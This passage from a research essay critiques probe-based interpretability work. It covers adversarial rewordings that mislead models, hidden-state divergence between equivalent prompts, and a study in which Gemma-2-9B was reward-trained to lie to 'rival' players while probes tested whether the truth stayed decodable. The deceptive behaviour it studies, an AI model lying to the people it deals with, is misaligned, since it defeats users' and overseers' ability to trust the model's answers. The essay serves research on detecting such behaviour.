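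Sensitivity to context can be appropriate. In a larger Llama 2 model, Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of a statement in the "false" direction and found that the probability of a later claim it supported fell by up to ten points. The model therefore seems to use this direction to carry conclusions from one sentence to the next. However, contrast-consistent search gave different results when the prompt described a careful professor, a detail that has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

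An equivalent test for wishes could use a traveller who mentions a sister in Leeds before asking for directions to the gate. That remark should not change the output of a probe for how the traveller weighs speed against walking, but a remark about a knee operation should. An experiment could apply the same error score to such remarks, with the knee operation as the relevant context.

### Where two wordings diverge inside the model

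Rewording a question can still change a strong model's answer. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite factual questions so that they keep their meaning but mislead other models. They tested only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On one set of simple questions, a single rewrite misled GPT-5 9.9 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 40.1 percent of the time. With five rewrites per question, at least one misled GPT-5 on 26.0 percent of the questions and Qwen on 86.7 percent.

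If every rewrite had the same independent chance of misleading GPT-5, at least one of five would succeed on about 41 percent of the questions. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that rewording changes some of its answers more easily than others. The rates may be somewhat too high, because another model judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, and the training rewarded any rewrite that passed this judge and produced a wrong answer. This favours rewrites that change the meaning in ways the judge misses.

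To explain such failures, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed the hidden states of equivalent prompts through eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. The prompts put the same multiple-choice question into twelve templates. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two templates at some layer, then approximately

|difference in log-probability of the answer| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

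where ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is the distance between the states and ‖g‖ measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained drew pictures of the same kind together over most of its layers.

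The two distances are not comparable. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, and two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. For two vectors of the same length n with an angle θ between them,

distance = n · √(2 − 2 cos θ).

If cos θ is 0.9, two vectors of length 10 are 4.5 apart, and two vectors of length 100 are 45 apart. Each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state, which tends to make it longer, so the distance could grow tenfold while the angle stays the same. The reported distances don't show how much of the growth is due to length.

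Some growth would also occur in any model, because several templates end in the same word, "Answer:". Their hidden states at that position start out nearly identical and diverge only as attention brings in differences from earlier in the prompt. A better measure would divide the distance between two wordings of one question by the distance between two different questions. If rewordings were 70 apart and different questions 200 apart, the hidden states would still mainly reflect the question.

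Rewording could move a model's internal state a long way without changing a linear probe's output, because the output depends only on movement along the probe's weights. With w = (1, 0), the states (2, 0) and (2, 70) are 70 apart, but w·h is 2 for both.

Liu and Chu did test whether the distance affects the output, by replacing the hidden state at one layer with the state from the other wording, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with swapped replies. In Qwen1.5-4B without this replacement, the answer's log-probability differed between the two wordings by 2.49 on average, so one wording typically made the answer about 12 times as probable as the other.

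| Depth of the replacement | Remaining difference | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0 |
| One quarter | 1.66 | 33 |
| One half | 1.06 | 57 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 71 |

Most of the effect of wording was therefore already in the hidden state before the last quarter of the layers. This is evidence against the idea that the model's judgment stays the same under both wordings until the final layers distort it. The evidence is limited because the replaced state also contains information about the format, such as whether to answer with a letter. A model could make the same judgment under both wordings and still be less likely to output "B" under one of them. The results also don't show at which layer the difference between the wordings begins. Replacing the state at a later layer should remove more of the difference wherever it begins, because the rest of the original prompt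 has fewer layers in which to reintroduce it.

Yu and colleagues give an example of one failure that bears more directly on the judgment. They plot, layer by layer, whether the model favours the correct or the incorrect answer token after the rewrite. One case can't establish the layer at which wordings usually diverge. Probabilities at a middle layer can also miss information that the output layer cannot yet decode, as Mukherjee and Sitaram showed with model judges. Feldhus and colleagues found that renaming a prompt's labels changed the circuit for a judgment, but that doesn't identify the layer either. A researcher could look for it by applying one fixed probe to both wordings at every layer and checking where its outputs differ.

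### When two labels coincide in the training data

A probe can pass every rewording test and still track something other than its label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on allies receives identical labels whether the researcher means to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Training therefore produces the same probe in both cases, and nothing in the data determines which of the two it tracks. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival the two labels are always opposites, so for any such probe

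AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth when applied to rivals. Because the prescribed answer to rivals was the opposite of the truth, the same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for that answer. A new probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly, so the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

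That comparison has two weaknesses. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only detect a copy of it. The result shows that the truth remained decodable, but it doesn't show that the model believed or used it.

Coinciding labels don't always produce a reversed probe. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained on allies had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97 for the truth. Which label a probe tracks depends on the model and can't be determined from the training data.

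The same mistake is easy to make with users' wishes, because most users want what people in their situation usually want. In this invented example, the usual reply suits most travellers in that situation.

| Traveller | This traveller's wish | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is late for a flight | Quickest route | Quickest route |
| Has a bad knee | Least walking | Least walking |
| Has a bad knee but says speed matters more today | Quickest route | Least walking |
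| Is late for a flight but says a long walk is impossible | Least walking | Quickest route |

A probe trained on the first two kinds of traveller could be perfectly accurate by tracking either column. Rewording their requests would not show which column it tracks, because both labels stay the same in every version. Only testing it on the last two travellers would show this, because a probe that tracks the usual reply will get both of them wrong.

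Human annotators' labels don't solve this problem if all the examples are typical. Kwon's messages with unstated wishes have this weakness, but the messages that state the wish avoid it because they pair the same birdhouse with both wishes.

The answer format can also correlate with the user's wish. If "A" always stands for the quickest route, a probe meant to detect the wish may instead learn which letter the model is about to output. Jayabahu avoided this by choosing new letters for every trial, so the letter no longer matched the wish.

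Both the training data and the test data need to include atypical users. If a probe trained only on typical travellers fails on the last two kinds, either the hidden states don't encode the wish or the probe has learned the wrong column. Training on all four kinds, labelled with what each traveller wants, makes the two columns differ in the training data.

Retraining the probe for each new wording creates another ambiguity, because a change in score may come from the new probe rather than from the model's signal. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen different instructions for playing the game and probed its hidden states. Probes retrained on the allies under each instruction had AUCs for the truth on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a separate instruction and left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080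 on rivals and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

The instability in that case came from the retraining, not from the hidden states. Haller and colleagues also retrained their probes, but they trained and tested each one on the same kind of statement, so their probes could not reverse in this way. A test for wishes could train one probe on all four kinds of traveller, fix it, and check whether its output stays the same under a new wording. If the output changes, a second probe trained on that wording would show whether the wish can still be decoded from the hidden states.
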